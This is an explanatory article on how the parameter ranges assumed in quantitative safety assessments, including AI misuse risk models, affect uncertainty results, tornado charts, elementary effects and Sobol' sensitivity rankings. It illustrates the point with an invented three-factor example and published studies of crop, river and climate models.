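# How Assumed Parameter Ranges Affect the Conclusions of Safety Evaluations

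## Where assumed ranges enter a safety assessment

A quantitative safety assessment is a numerical estimate of how likely some harm is and how bad it would be. Engineers developed the method for nuclear power plants in the 1970s and later applied it to spaceflight, and environmental regulators use a similar method for pollutants. More recently, researchers have begun to apply it to artificial intelligence, often to estimate the risk of misuse, such as someone releasing a pathogen or shutting down a hospital's computers with an AI system's help. These estimates depend on quantities that nobody knows exactly, so assessors usually give each one a range of values. The ranges are also assumptions, and changing them can change the conclusion.

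Much of the field works from Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk as a "set of triplets" (*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, 1981). The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) phrases the three parts as questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? It adds a fourth question, about the time horizon, because a 1% risk has no clear meaning without a stated period, such as a year or a century.

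### From inputs to a verdict

The inputs of an assessment are its parameters. A parameter is a quantity that a risk model needs as an input, such as a success rate or a number of actors. (Statisticians also use the word for the constants that fix the shape of a probability distribution, and EPA's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997), a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, prefers that second meaning and warns that people confuse the two.)

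A model then combines the parameters into a result. For AI misuse, it starts from a threat model, which is a structured account of how an AI capability could lead to harm, by which actors and through which steps. The arithmetic can then be simple. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a paper from the research organisation SaferAI, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply four quantities: the number of actors who attempt a given kind of attack, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attack causes. They estimate actors and attempts separately because AI could both give more people an incentive to attack and let each attacker work faster. They also estimate everything with and without AI. The difference is the uplift, which is the increase in an actor's success, or in total risk, that access to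 an AI system causes.

The assessor reaches a conclusion by comparing the result with a threshold. Murray and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 aircraft years. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2025) cites the EPA's goal that pollutants in the environment should cause cancer in fewer than one person in a million.

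AI developers' safety frameworks, as Murray and colleagues described them in late 2025, mostly rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Murray and colleagues object that capability is only the source of the risk. A test score doesn't measure how many people would want to misuse a system or which targets they would pick. Anyone who treats the score as a measure of danger is therefore assuming values for those parameters, perhaps without writing them down.

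### An invented example with three factors

A small example makes the mechanics easier to see. All of its numbers are inventions, and they describe no actual weapon or AI system. Suppose that

incidents per year = capable actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success

and that an assessor has settled on these values:

| Parameter | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | 20,000 | 10,000 to 40,000 |
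| Attempts per actor per year | 1 in a million | 0.1 to 10 in a million |
| Probability of success | 10% | about 3.2% to 32% |

The true value is as likely to be above the median as below it. At the median values, the 20,000 actors together make 0.02 attempts a year, or one every 50 years, and one attempt in ten succeeds. This gives 0.002 incidents a year, or one every 500 years. At rates this low, the expected number of incidents in a year is almost the same as the probability of at least one, so "0.2% a year" can describe either. The example leaves out the damage term, so it covers how often incidents happen but not how bad they are.

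The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so the assessor allows a 5% chance that the true figure lies below the range and a 5% chance that it lies above. Within these ranges, the number of actors could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the success rate by about 3.2, and the rate of attempts by ten.

### Point estimates, ranges and distributions

The 0.2% is a point estimate, a single number with no indication of how far off it might be. A plausible range adds the lowest and highest values the assessor takes seriously, by convention the 5th and 95th percentiles. If the assessor also states a probability that the true value lies inside it, usually 90%, the range is a credible interval. A distribution also specifies how likely each part of the range is and how much probability lies in the tails beyond it. Institutions report their uncertainty at all of these levels. The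 European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) lists eight forms, from conclusions that mention no uncertainty, through precise and approximate probabilities, to full distributions.

Using distributions instead of ranges alone greatly changes the result of the example. Multiplying the three low ends together gives about 0.003% a year, while multiplying the three high ends gives about 12.6%, some four thousand times as much. But if the parameters are independent, the chance that all three lie above their 95th percentiles at once is one in 8,000, so multiplying the high ends treats an unlikely combination as an ordinary possibility.

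Monte Carlo simulation avoids the problem. A computer draws a random value for each parameter from its distribution, computes the result, and repeats this many thousands of times to produce a distribution of results. If the three parameters in the example are independent and each follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the middle 90% of results runs from about 0.014% to about 2.9% a year. This range still spans a factor of roughly two hundred, but it is far narrower than the one from multiplying the extremes.

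The simulation also assumes that its parameters are independent, which is not a safe assumption. Murray and colleagues concede that more actors would probably try if success became more likely, and that their model omits this link. If high values of one parameter tend to come with high values of another, the true spread of results is wider than the simulation shows. Under EPA's 1997 policy, assessors should discuss any moderate or strong correlation between inputs and account for it.

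### Ignorance and real variation

A range can represent a lack of knowledge, which risk analysts call epistemic uncertainty. It can also represent real differences between people, places or occasions, which they call variability or, where chance produces the differences, aleatory uncertainty. Paté-Cornell explains the distinction with a die. If the die is known to be fair, each face has a probability of one in six, and the uncertainty about the next throw is aleatory. If the die may be loaded, there is also epistemic uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

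EPA's *Exposure Factors Handbook* (2011) gives a more practical example, lead in drinking water. People drink different amounts of water, and a survey can measure this variability. A risk model may use a single constant for the fraction of swallowed lead that passes into the blood, but nobody is sure of its value. More research can reduce that uncertainty, but it can only describe the differences in how much people drink more accurately. Some writers count variability as a kind of uncertainty, but the handbook advises assessors to keep the two separate.

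The three-factor example contains both variation and uncertainty. Of the 20,000 capable actors, nearly all would never attempt anything and a handful might try repeatedly. This variation would remain even if the assessor knew every actor personally. The range of 0.1 to 10 in a million reflects the assessor's uncertainty about the average. An assessor who measured how much individual actors differ and used that spread as the range for the average would get the width wrong, probably by a lot. Even perfect knowledge of all three parameters would establish only the odds of an incident next year.

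Published models do not always include both uncertainty about the parameters and random variation in outcomes. In the simulation that Murray and colleagues describe, all the randomness reflects the experts' uncertainty about the parameters. They left out variation from one run of events to the next for simplicity, and they say the method probably underestimates the total risk where a few extreme events account for much of the harm. A credible interval from such a model is an interval for the average, so an actual bad year could lie well outside it.

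### What a range changes

The range assumed for a parameter affects the spread of an assessment's result, the ranking of its inputs, and whether the result meets a threshold.

Uncertainty analysis works out the spread, which is how uncertain the result is given the uncertainty of the inputs. The range of 0.014% to 2.9% above is a simple example. Suppose the assessor decides that the rate of attempts is no more doubtful than the success rate, and cuts the range for the rate of attempts to a factor of 3.2 either way. The median stays at 0.2%, but the upper end of the result drops from 2.9% to about 1.2%. This is an improvement if new evidence supports the cut, but the result looks just as precise if the assessor merely felt more confident.

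Sensitivity analysis ranks inputs by how much the result, or its uncertainty, depends on them. Pianosi and Salwey (2024) describe the usual procedure. The analyst characterises the uncertainty of each input, samples combinations of values, runs the model on every combination, examines the spread of the outputs, and then divides that spread among the inputs. A common measure is the Sobol' index, the share of the result's variance due to one input, either alone (first-order) or together with its interactions with the others (total). Because the analyst sets each input's range in the first step, the range helps determine these shares. Pianosi and Salwey warn that where several ranges are defensible, the choice between them can strongly affect the results.

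According to the textbook chapter *Sensitivity Analysis*, analysts use these rankings to decide which inputs deserve more measurement and which they can safely fix at a single value. They may therefore stop examining an input only because its assumed range was too narrow. A ranking can also show that a model is unfit for its purpose. Pianosi and Salwey cite a study of coastal flood defences in which, over the medium term, the modellers' choice of one very uncertain wave parameter affected the predictions far more than the scenarios for climate change and sea-level rise did. They conclude that nobody should use that model to assess climate impacts over such a period, since its results would mainly reflect the modellers' assumptions.

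The verdict depends on where the threshold falls. If a regulator sets a limit between 0.2% and 2.9% a year, an assessor who compares the median with that limit will pass the system, and one who compares the 95th percentile will fail it, on the same calculation. Paté-Cornell regards this choice as part of risk management, where the decision maker's attitude to risk belongs, and wants it kept out of the risk estimate. A parameter's break-even value is the value at which the conclusion changes. Whether that value lies inside the plausible range is often the most useful thing to know about a disputed parameter.

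### Why AI misuse depends on ranges more than engineering does

Engineers need ranges too. According to Paté-Cornell, the designers of the first nuclear power plants had no operating record, so they drew what they could from the reactors in US Navy submarines. Assessors of AI misuse have less to draw on. Their position is closer to that of analysts of nuclear terrorism, who have few past cases to study. The National Academies report that one large terrorism database contains 13 events involving radiological weapons, ten of them by a single person in Japan who posted envelopes of radioactive minerals to government offices over three days. Estimating a frequency from such data requires choosing a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the one being assessed, and with only 13 events the estimate depends almost entirely on that choice. Assessors are often left with expert elicitation,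 a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements, usually ranges, from people who know the subject.

Unlike a corroding pipe, an attacker adapts, looking for the valve that inspectors skip and perhaps changing course again once defenders notice. This makes past frequencies less useful because, as the National Academies point out, past statistics hold only if the system has not changed. AI systems also change quickly. Murray and colleagues observe that tests in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, and studies of how much it helps people, apply to one model and soon go out of date, while reports of real incidents are still too scarce for statistics. They make a partial exception for biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years at least puts an upper limit on the rate.

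The hardest case is an attack that some group could not carry out at all before AI. The companion paper on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), considers unskilled attackers who gain access to a new kind of target. Without AI, the numbers of actors and attempts are both zero. An assessor can usually ask experts by what factor AI would raise an existing rate, but that method fails here because any multiple of zero is zero. Someone instead has to choose absolute numbers without a baseline, and the paper treats finding justifiable ones as a different modelling problem from estimating a relative change.

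## Why a wider range makes an input look more important

Assumed ranges affect how a sensitivity analysis ranks inputs because most analysts define importance in terms of variation. Rutjens, Band and colleagues (2023), in *Elementary effects for models with dimensional inputs of arbitrary type and range*, give the example of a sum, Y = X₁ + X₂, in which X₁ can lie anywhere from 0 to 10 and X₂ anywhere from 100 to 101. X₂ supplies most of the total, but X₁ supplies about 99% of the variance. Sensitivity analysts usually want to explain why Y is uncertain rather than why it is large, so they would call X₁ the important input. By their definition, an input with a very narrow range is unimportant, however much it adds to the total.

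The simplest measure of sensitivity is the derivative, the rate at which the result changes as one input changes, at some chosen point. Yi, Wang and Taflanidis note in their lecture notes that the derivative does not depend on the input's range or distribution. In the sum above, both inputs have a derivative of 1. To learn how much uncertainty an input causes, an analyst has to combine the derivative with some measure of how far the input could move, which comes from the assumed range. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) lists the properties that a good sensitivity measure should have, and the first is that it should reflect both the range of each input and the shape of its distribution.

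### Swings and tornado charts

Many analysts start with a one-at-a-time analysis. They set every input to its central value, then move one input to the low end of its range and then to the high end, recording the result each time. They return that input to its central value before moving the next one. The difference between the two results is the input's swing. A tornado chart shows the swings as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top.

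For the three-factor example, where the central result is 0.2% a year, the bars are:

| Parameter | Result at low end | Result at high end | Swing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per actor | 0.02% | 2% | 1.98 |
| Probability of success | about 0.06% | about 0.63% | 0.57 |
| Capable actors | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 |

The result is proportional to each of the three parameters, so each bar reproduces the range assumed for that parameter. Attempts rank first because the assessor gave them a hundredfold range. With a tenfold range around the same median, their bar would be the same length as the bar for success.

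Analysts also draw these charts in other ways. In the published version of their paper (2019), Saltelli and colleagues describe a tornado plot as showing the effect of moving each assumption by a fixed amount in either direction, which removes the differences between ranges. They also give a one-at-a-time measure that divides the swing by the distance the input moved. For a linear model, this measure equals the slope, whatever the range. Because two analysts can run the same model on the same ranges and publish different rankings, a reader needs to know which quantity the bars represent.

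### Elementary effects and the need to scale them

A one-at-a-time analysis starts from a single central point. The statistician Max Morris proposed a method, popular for models with dozens of inputs, that repeats the analysis from many starting points. The computer picks a random point within the ranges, moves one input by a set step, and divides the change in the result by the size of the step. This ratio is called an elementary effect. The computer then moves the next input from the new point, and continues until every input has moved once. A path through k inputs takes k + 1 runs of the model. After several paths, the analyst ranks the inputs by the average absolute size of their effects. If an input's effects differ a lot between points, the model is nonlinear in that input or the input interacts with others.

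Most descriptions of the method assume that every input runs from 0 to 1. According to Rutjens and colleagues, the method can give wrong rankings when the inputs have other ranges or have units. They take Y = X₁ + X₂ again, now with X₁ between 0 and 20 and X₂ between 9 and 11. Both inputs average 10 and every elementary effect equals 1, so the inputs tie if the effects aren't scaled. Multiplying each effect by the width of its input's range gives 20 for X₁ and 2 for X₂. Multiplying by the input's average instead gives 10 for both, another tie, although X₁ clearly causes most of the variation.

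Effects can also be hard to compare because they have different units. In Y = X₁² + X₂, the effect of X₁ has the unit of X₁, while the effect of X₂ has no unit. Switching from kilometres to millimetres can therefore make X₁ go from negligible to dominant, even though the system is the same. Multiplying each effect by its input's range removes the problem, because all the effects then have the unit of the result.

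Rutjens and colleagues tested their scaled measures on several functions and concluded that scaling is necessary for a correct ranking, meaning one that agrees with their definition of importance as a contribution to the result's variance. They also acknowledge a significant drawback. Scaling makes the effects depend directly on the input's distribution, which the analyst may be unsure of. The range for a parameter such as the number of attempts per actor is largely a judgement, so the scaled effect is largely a judgement too.

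### Shares of variance in a sum

The first-order Sobol' index of an input Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = V(E(Y | Xᵢ)) / V(Y)

where E is an average and V a variance. To compute the numerator, the analyst holds Xᵢ at one value, averages the result over all the other inputs, repeats this for values of Xᵢ across its range, and takes the variance of those averages. The denominator is the variance of the result when everything varies. If the inputs are independent, Sᵢ is the fraction of the variance that the analyst could expect to remove by learning the true value of Xᵢ.

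The range of Xᵢ affects both parts of this formula, and the ranges of all the other inputs affect the denominator. A linear model shows how. Suppose

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + aₖXₖ

and each input is independent and uniform, meaning that every value in its range is equally likely. A uniform input with a range of width w has variance w²/12. Multiplying it by a constant a multiplies the variance by a², and the variances of independent terms add up. So

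V(Y) = (a₁²w₁² + … + aₖ²wₖ²) / 12

and the share due to input i is

Sᵢ = aᵢ²wᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²wⱼ²

because the twelves cancel. The coefficient aᵢ describes the system, and the width wᵢ describes the assessor's uncertainty about one part of it. The formula treats them identically. An input with a coefficient of 1 and a range of width 10 has the same share as one with a coefficient of 10 and a range of width 1. Analysts who fit a straight-line model to simulation results often report the standardised regression coefficient, which SciML's *Global Sensitivity Analysis* defines as the input's coefficient times the square root of its variance over the result's variance. In a linear model with independent inputs, the square of that number is the share above.

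Variance grows with the square of a range's width, so a wide range counts for more in shares of variance than in a tornado chart, which shows swings. With widths of 20 and 2, the swings differ by a factor of 10, but the shares of variance are about 99% and 1%. If two inputs start with equal shares and the assessor doubles the width of one range, that input's share rises from 50% to 80%.

The ranking of inputs depends only on the relative widths of their ranges. An assessor who makes every range half as wide as it should be will report a result that is far too precise but still rank the inputs correctly. The ranking becomes less accurate when the assessor is more overconfident about some inputs than others, which can easily happen when a different expert sets each range.

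### Shares of variance in a product

Most models of misuse multiply their parameters. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln Y = ln X₁ + ln X₂ + … + ln Xₖ

If each input is lognormal, the 5th and 95th percentiles of its logarithm lie 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the median. Write rᵢ for the upper end of the range divided by the lower end. Then ln rᵢ is 3.29 standard deviations, and the variance of ln Xᵢ is (ln rᵢ / 3.29)². If the inputs are independent, these variances add up, the 3.29 cancels, and the share of the variance of ln Y due to input i is

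(ln rᵢ)² / Σ (ln rⱼ)²

No coefficient appears in this formula. In a plain product, the assumed ranges alone determine the ranking.

The ratios in the three-factor example are 4 for actors, 100 for attempts and 10 for success. Their squared logarithms are about 1.92, 21.21 and 5.30, which add up to 28.43. The first column of figures below gives each factor's share of this total. The next column gives the shares after the assessor narrows the range for attempts to a ratio of 10, and the last column gives them after the assessor also widens the range for success to a ratio of 100.

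| Parameter | Original ranges | Attempts narrowed | Success also widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | 7% | 15% | 7% |
| Attempts per actor | 75% | 42% | 19% |
| Probability of success | 19% | 42% | 75% |

(Some columns do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.)

With the original ranges, an assessor who could fund only one study would examine how often capable people attempt an attack, but with the ranges in the last column, the same assessor would examine why attempts fail, even though the formula for incidents is the same. The share due to actors also doubles in the middle column without any new information about actors.

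The widened range for success could run from 0.3% to 30%. Keeping the old median of 10% would put the upper end at 100%, and one draw in twenty would be a probability above 100%. Even with the lower range, about six draws in a thousand exceed 100%, so an assessor would have to cut them off, which changes the shares slightly. With the widened range, the result spans a factor of roughly two hundred, as it did with the original ranges. A reader who saw only the width of the final range could not tell that the ranking had reversed.

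Anyone with a stake in an evaluation's outcome can try to influence it through the choice of ranges. Saltelli and colleagues report that in regulatory disputes, regulated firms tend to inflate uncertainty to deter regulation, while regulators tend to deflate it. They recommend auditing whether the analyst has stretched or shrunk each input's uncertainty to reach a desired result. An honest assessor can produce the same distortion by giving a familiar parameter a narrow range out of habit.

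### Why the choice of scale matters

The shares above are fractions of the variance of the logarithm of the result. Many analysts instead compute Sobol' indices for the result itself, which gives quite different numbers.

For a product of independent inputs, averaging over the other inputs leaves Xᵢ multiplied by a constant. If the inputs are lognormal and σᵢ² is the variance of ln Xᵢ, the first-order index works out as

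Sᵢ = (exp(σᵢ²) − 1) / (exp(Σσⱼ²) − 1)

In the three-factor example, the variances σᵢ² are about 0.18 for actors, 1.96 for attempts and 0.49 for success. The first-order indices are therefore about 0.015, 0.475 and 0.049, which add up to 0.54. The remaining 0.46 comes from interactions, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. For example, raising the success rate from 3.2% to 32% adds many incidents if attempts are frequent but hardly any if they are rare. There are no interactions on the logarithmic scale, because a tenfold rise in the success rate always adds the same amount to ln Y.

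The total index, which includes these interactions, is the share of variance that would remain, on average, if the assessor knew all the other inputs exactly:

Tᵢ = 1 − V(E(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)) / V(Y)

In the example, the total indices are about 0.18 for actors, 0.93 for attempts and 0.42 for success. They add up to more than 1 because each interaction counts towards every input involved. The first-order index for success is only 0.049, so learning the true success rate would by itself remove only about 5% of the variance. But an assessor who fixed success at a single value for that reason would be ignoring a parameter that matters a great deal in combination with attempts. The total index is therefore the better guide to which inputs can be dropped.

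The amount of interaction also depends on the ranges. Narrowing the range for attempts to a ratio of 10 reduces the interaction share from 46% to about 33%, and attempts and success then each have a first-order index of about 0.29.

Both scales are valid, but they measure different kinds of uncertainty. The raw variance mostly reflects the worst outcomes. In the example, the highest 5% of results account for about 95% of it and pull the mean up to about 0.74% a year, nearly four times the median. The raw scale suits someone who cares about the absolute number of incidents, such as a planner who would regard ten times as many as ten times as bad. The logarithmic scale gives a tenfold error the same weight at the low end as at the high end, so it suits someone trying to get the order of magnitude right. The raw indices are also harder to estimate. The textbook chapter *Sensitivity Analysis*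 reports concerns that heavy-tailed distributions can bias variance-based indices, and in a simulation like this one a few extreme draws can change them.

### When the range stops short of a step

In sums and products, a wider range always gives an input a larger share. Other models can behave differently, especially where something changes abruptly. Suppose, as another invented case, that an assessor expects between 0 and 2 incidents per decade from a background cause, with every value equally likely. An AI system adds 10 more incidents per decade if its capability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.7, and adds none otherwise. The assessor doesn't know the capability and treats every value in some range as equally likely. The share of variance due to capability then depends on where that range ends:

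| Assumed range of capability | Share of variance due to capability |
|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0% |
| 0.2 to 0.72 | 92% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 98% |

When capability ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, it has no bar on a tornado chart, and its elementary effects and both of its Sobol' indices are zero. An analyst following the usual advice would fix capability at a single value and study the background cause instead. Extending the range by 0.12 makes capability responsible for almost all the variation in the output. Running more simulations over the shorter range wouldn't reveal this, because every run would stay below the step.

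Widening can also reduce an input's contribution, because the variance in such a model depends on the share of the range that lies on each side of the step. A range of 0.6 to 0.8 puts half of the probability above the step, which gives the extra incidents a variance of 25. A wider range of 0 to 0.8 puts only an eighth of the probability above the step, and the variance falls to about 11.

Saltelli (2011), in *Sensitivity auditing*, describes a real case with the same structure. The safety assessment for Yucca Mountain, a proposed repository for radioactive waste in the United States, combined 286 submodels and relied on water taking a long time to seep from the surface down to the waste. It assumed that between 0.02 and 1 millimetre of water a year would percolate through the rock. Later evidence suggested the figure could be about four orders of magnitude higher. If the true rate is around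 3,000 millimetres a year, Saltelli argues, the sensitivity analysis is useless. The assumed range was in the wrong place, although it wasn't especially narrow, with an upper end fifty times its lower end.

A parameter fixed at one value is the extreme case, because its range has no width. Its share is zero whatever its real influence, and as Saltelli points out, the modeller doesn't learn how important it is. He quotes a test from the econometrician Edward Leamer, who would trust a conclusion only if the alternative assumptions are wide enough to be credible and the resulting conclusions are still narrow enough to be useful. In the invented case, the range of 0.2 to 0.6 gives a useful answer, but it passes the test only if the assessor has good grounds for ruling out 0.7.

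### What one-at-a-time variation misses

Even with well-chosen ranges, moving one input at a time leaves most combinations of inputs unexamined. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric argument for this. Three inputs can be treated as the three dimensions of a cube, so that every combination of values is a point inside it. An analyst who starts at the centre and moves one input to either end of its range reaches the middle of a face, never a corner. All the points the analyst visits lie within a sphere that just touches the faces, which fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills about 0.25% of the equivalent cube.

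How much this matters depends on the model. In a linear model, the corners hold no surprises, because the effect of moving two inputs is the sum of the effects of moving each one. Interactions are what make the corners different. Bolado-Lavin and Costescu Badea (2008), in *Review of Sensitivity Analysis Methods and Experience*, a European Commission report on nuclear waste repositories, use the function

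y = 0.2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂

with both inputs between 0 and 1. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 adds one unit to the result if x₁ is 0 and three units if x₁ is 1. A one-at-a-time analysis reports only the figure for whatever central value of x₁ the analyst chose.

In the same function, the range of one input can change the influence of another. If x₂ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1.2 units on average. If the assessor assumes x₂ is at most 0.1, the calculated average is only 0.3 units. So an assessor who gets the range of x₂ wrong will also misjudge the influence of x₁, even if the range for x₁ is right.

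One-at-a-time analysis remains common. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers from 19 fields in 2019 and kept 280 that contained an uncertainty or sensitivity analysis. Analysts varied one input at a time in 34% of these papers and varied inputs together in 41%. The rest had no sensitivity analysis or an unclear one. The reviewers judged that 42% of the papers failed to explore the inputs properly. A linear model would justify the one-at-a-time method, but they could confirm that the model was linear in only about 7% of the papers.

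A tornado chart can rank parameters correctly even when the model is nonlinear, so these figures don't mean that 42% of the rankings were wrong. The three-factor example is nonlinear, and its chart puts the parameters in the same order as the Sobol' indices do, because a product becomes a sum on a logarithmic scale. The chart is a less reliable guide to the total uncertainty. Its longest bar runs from 0.02% to 2% a year, while varying all three parameters in the simulation gave 0.014% to 2.9%. Saltelli and colleagues found papers that took the most extreme one-at-a-time results as the full range of uncertainty, which leaves out every case where two inputs are high or low together.

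### Varying every input by 10%

Some analysts avoid choosing a range for each input by moving every input up and down by the same percentage, often 10%. In the three-factor example, the result then varies between 0.18% and 0.22%, whether the input moved is actors, attempts or success. The three parameters look equally important, as they would in any plain product, whatever the evidence behind each one.

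The tie correctly describes how strongly the model responds to a proportional change in each input. It doesn't show which input causes the most uncertainty, because the assessor may know one parameter to within 10% and another only to within a factor of ten. Rutjens and colleagues make the same criticism of relative sensitivity indices, which rescale the slope by reference values and ignore how much the inputs vary. In the formula for products, varying every parameter by the same percentage amounts to assuming that they all have the same ratio between their upper and lower ends.

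One of their test cases shows how large the difference can be. The Penman–Monteith equation estimates how much energy evaporation takes up over an area of land, and three of its inputs enter only as a product: the density of the air, its heat capacity, and its vapour pressure deficit (how far the air is from holding all the moisture it could). A 10% change in any of the three therefore changes the result by exactly the same amount. But the assumed ranges are very different, and so are the total Sobol' indices that Rutjens and colleagues report:

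| Input | Assumed range | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Density of air (kg per cubic metre) | 1.1 to 1.3 | 0.008 |
| Heat capacity of air (J per kg per °C) | 1,000 to 1,050 | 0.0007 |
| Vapour pressure deficit (kPa) | 0.3 to 3 | 0.64 |

The vapour pressure deficit scores about 900 times as high as the heat capacity, and the whole difference comes from their ranges. The ranking is sensible here because the dryness of the air actually varies far more than its heat capacity. For an AI misuse parameter that nobody has measured, an equally large difference in scores might reflect only how confident the assessor felt.

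Percentages can also be arbitrary. Ten percent of 10°C is one degree, but the same temperature is about 283 kelvin, and 10% of that is 28 degrees. A probability of 95% cannot increase by 10%.

There are still good reasons to vary every input by the same percentage. Doing so is a quick way to check a model's code for mistakes. If the model simply multiplies its inputs together, for example, and raising one of them by 10% raises the result by 15%, the code has an error. Using the same percentage also ranks the inputs fairly when they are about equally uncertain in proportional terms. Rutjens and colleagues note that local methods may be informative when an analyst only wants to approximate the model within a small region.

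Varying each parameter by a fixed percentage is also useful for deciding what to change, as opposed to what to find out. If an official could cut any one of the three parameters by 10% at the same cost, each cut would lower the model's median result by the same amount, however wide the assessor's ranges are. Usually, though, the possible cuts differ in size. If one policy would halve the success rate and another would remove 5% of the capable actors, the median would fall from 0.2% to 0.1% under the first policy and to 0.19% under the second. To compare such policies, the assessor should vary each parameter by as much as a policy could realistically change it, which may be far more or far less than the uncertainty about its current value.

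## What happened when analysts changed the ranges

The three-factor example shows that a ranking can reverse when the ranges change, but it is invented, so it can't show how often this happens in real models. A few researchers have tested this by repeating a sensitivity analysis with different ranges or distributions. Most of them study crops, rivers, the climate or nuclear reactors, and their results differ.

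### Resampling the literature on a rice model

*Sensitivity analysis of a sensitivity analysis* (Paleari and Confalonieri, 2016) uses WARM, a model of rice growth, to study how much the ranking of parameters depends on the distributions assumed for them. Modellers often take these distributions from published measurements, so two modellers who read different papers will start from different distributions.

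The analysts simulated the choice of papers with the jackknife, which recalculates a statistic after leaving out some of the observations, usually one at a time. Suppose five papers give the values 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8 for a parameter. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 2.3. A modeller who missed the fifth paper would get a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 0.8. In a linear model, the parameter's contribution to the output variance would then be about an eighth as large.

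Paleari and Confalonieri calculated jackknife statistics for the published values and used them to generate a sample of distributions that a modeller might plausibly have chosen. For each set of distributions, they drew parameter values, ran WARM and computed the Sobol' indices. They therefore ran one sensitivity analysis, which varied the parameters, inside another that varied the distributions.

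The two most important parameters swapped places in 22% of the cases. The rankings also generally differed from those in earlier analyses of WARM under similar conditions. This happened even though WARM has very low "plasticity", meaning its sensitivities change little when it simulates different conditions.

The choice of method seems to have mattered less. Confalonieri, Bellocchi and colleagues had applied several methods to WARM in *Comparison of sensitivity analysis techniques* and found that, with few exceptions, the rankings agreed well with those from the Sobol' method. Even the simple Morris method, which averages elementary effects, did about as well as methods that require more computation. An analyst with limited time would probably have learned more about WARM by reading another paper on rice than by switching to a more sophisticated method.

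The 22% figure does not account for the size of the difference between swapped parameters. If two parameters have indices of 0.31 and 0.30, their order hardly matters, and an analyst who had planned to study both would still do so. The jackknife also represents only the disagreement among existing papers, so resampling them would not reveal a problem if every paper measured the parameter in the same unrepresentative way.

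### Ranges in models of rivers and crops

Hydrologists have the same difficulty with models that predict river flow from rainfall. *The impact of prior parameter ranges on model behaviour* (Almeida, Nijzink and colleagues, 2017) applied global sensitivity analysis to four such models in 27 European river catchments. It examined which parameters are most influential and how the prior ranges, which modellers assume before fitting a model to measurements, affect its predictions. The catchments cover many climates, landscapes and types of vegetation, so a range that suits one might not suit another. The conference abstract describes this design but gives no figures for how far the rankings of parameters moved, so it is better evidence that hydrologists had neglected the question than of how much the ranges matter.

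Another conference abstract, *A transparent approach for ranking sensitive parameters in hydrological models* (2020), proposes doing without ranges. The analyst first finds the parameter values that best reproduce the measured flow, then works out how far each parameter has to move to worsen the fit by a fixed amount, such as 0.02 on the Nash–Sutcliffe scale, where 1 is a perfect match. The shorter the distance, the more sensitive the model is to that parameter. This is close to calculating a break-even value for each input.

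With this method, the analyst still has to choose ranges, but at a later stage. One parameter may need a change measured in millimetres of soil depth and another a change measured in degrees. To say which change is smaller, the analyst needs to know how accurately people can measure each quantity, or how much it varies over the landscape. The abstract presents this as an advantage because the analyst then has to answer these questions openly.

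Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025) applied seven sensitivity methods to three simulators in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*. The simplest was GR6J, a river model with 6 parameters. SimplyP, a model of river flow and water quality, has up to 30, of which they analysed 13. STICS, which simulates crops and soil, has around 200, of which they started with more than 50 and ended with 12. The different methods generally produced very similar rankings, as they had for WARM. The team found specifying the parameter ranges "particularly critical".

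In the team's work with the STICS crop model, some combinations of parameters, each within its assumed range, produced a leaf area index (the area of leaves per area of ground) above 6, which crop specialists considered unreasonable. The team hadn't set out to study leaf area, but it narrowed the ranges of two parameters until the values became acceptable. An analyst who looked only at grain yield or nitrogen might have kept the original ranges and produced a ranking based partly on crops with unrealistic leaf areas.

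This procedure also carries some risk. The ranges will reflect what the specialists already believe about the outputs if they adjust the ranges until the outputs look right. They could instead keep the ranges and discard the unreasonable runs afterwards, but Newman and colleagues note that researchers are still studying how such filtering affects the results.

The study is weaker evidence about ranges than about methods. Newman and colleagues compared the methods systematically but did not rerun each analysis under a planned set of alternative ranges. They decided against Paleari and Confalonieri's procedure because the available literature was too limited or did not apply to their cases. Instead, the specialists chose the ranges and revised them as results came in.

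### A climate model whose top input kept its place

Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke (2017), in *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions*, obtained a more reassuring result with DICE, a model of the climate and the world economy by the economist William Nordhaus. They analysed how eight uncertain inputs affect the change in atmospheric temperature by 2100 if governments do nothing to control emissions. Nordhaus had chosen the original distributions, which he described as judgemental, and said that other researchers would choose differently.

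Borgonovo and colleagues used 19 sets of distributions. The first was Nordhaus's own. In 16 others, they changed the standard deviation of a single input, either halving it or raising it by 20%. In the last two, they lowered or raised all eight standard deviations together. These are the ranks of the six inputs whose positions they describe:

| Input | Rank under the 19 sets |
|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity (how much warming a given rise in carbon dioxide causes) | 1st in all |
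| Cost of a technology that could replace fossil fuels | 2nd in 16, 3rd in 2, 4th in 1 |
| Level at which world population settles | 2nd in 3, 3rd in 16 |
| A coefficient for the movement of carbon between air and sea | 6th in all |
| Growth in productivity | 7th in all |
| Total fossil fuel available | 8th in all |

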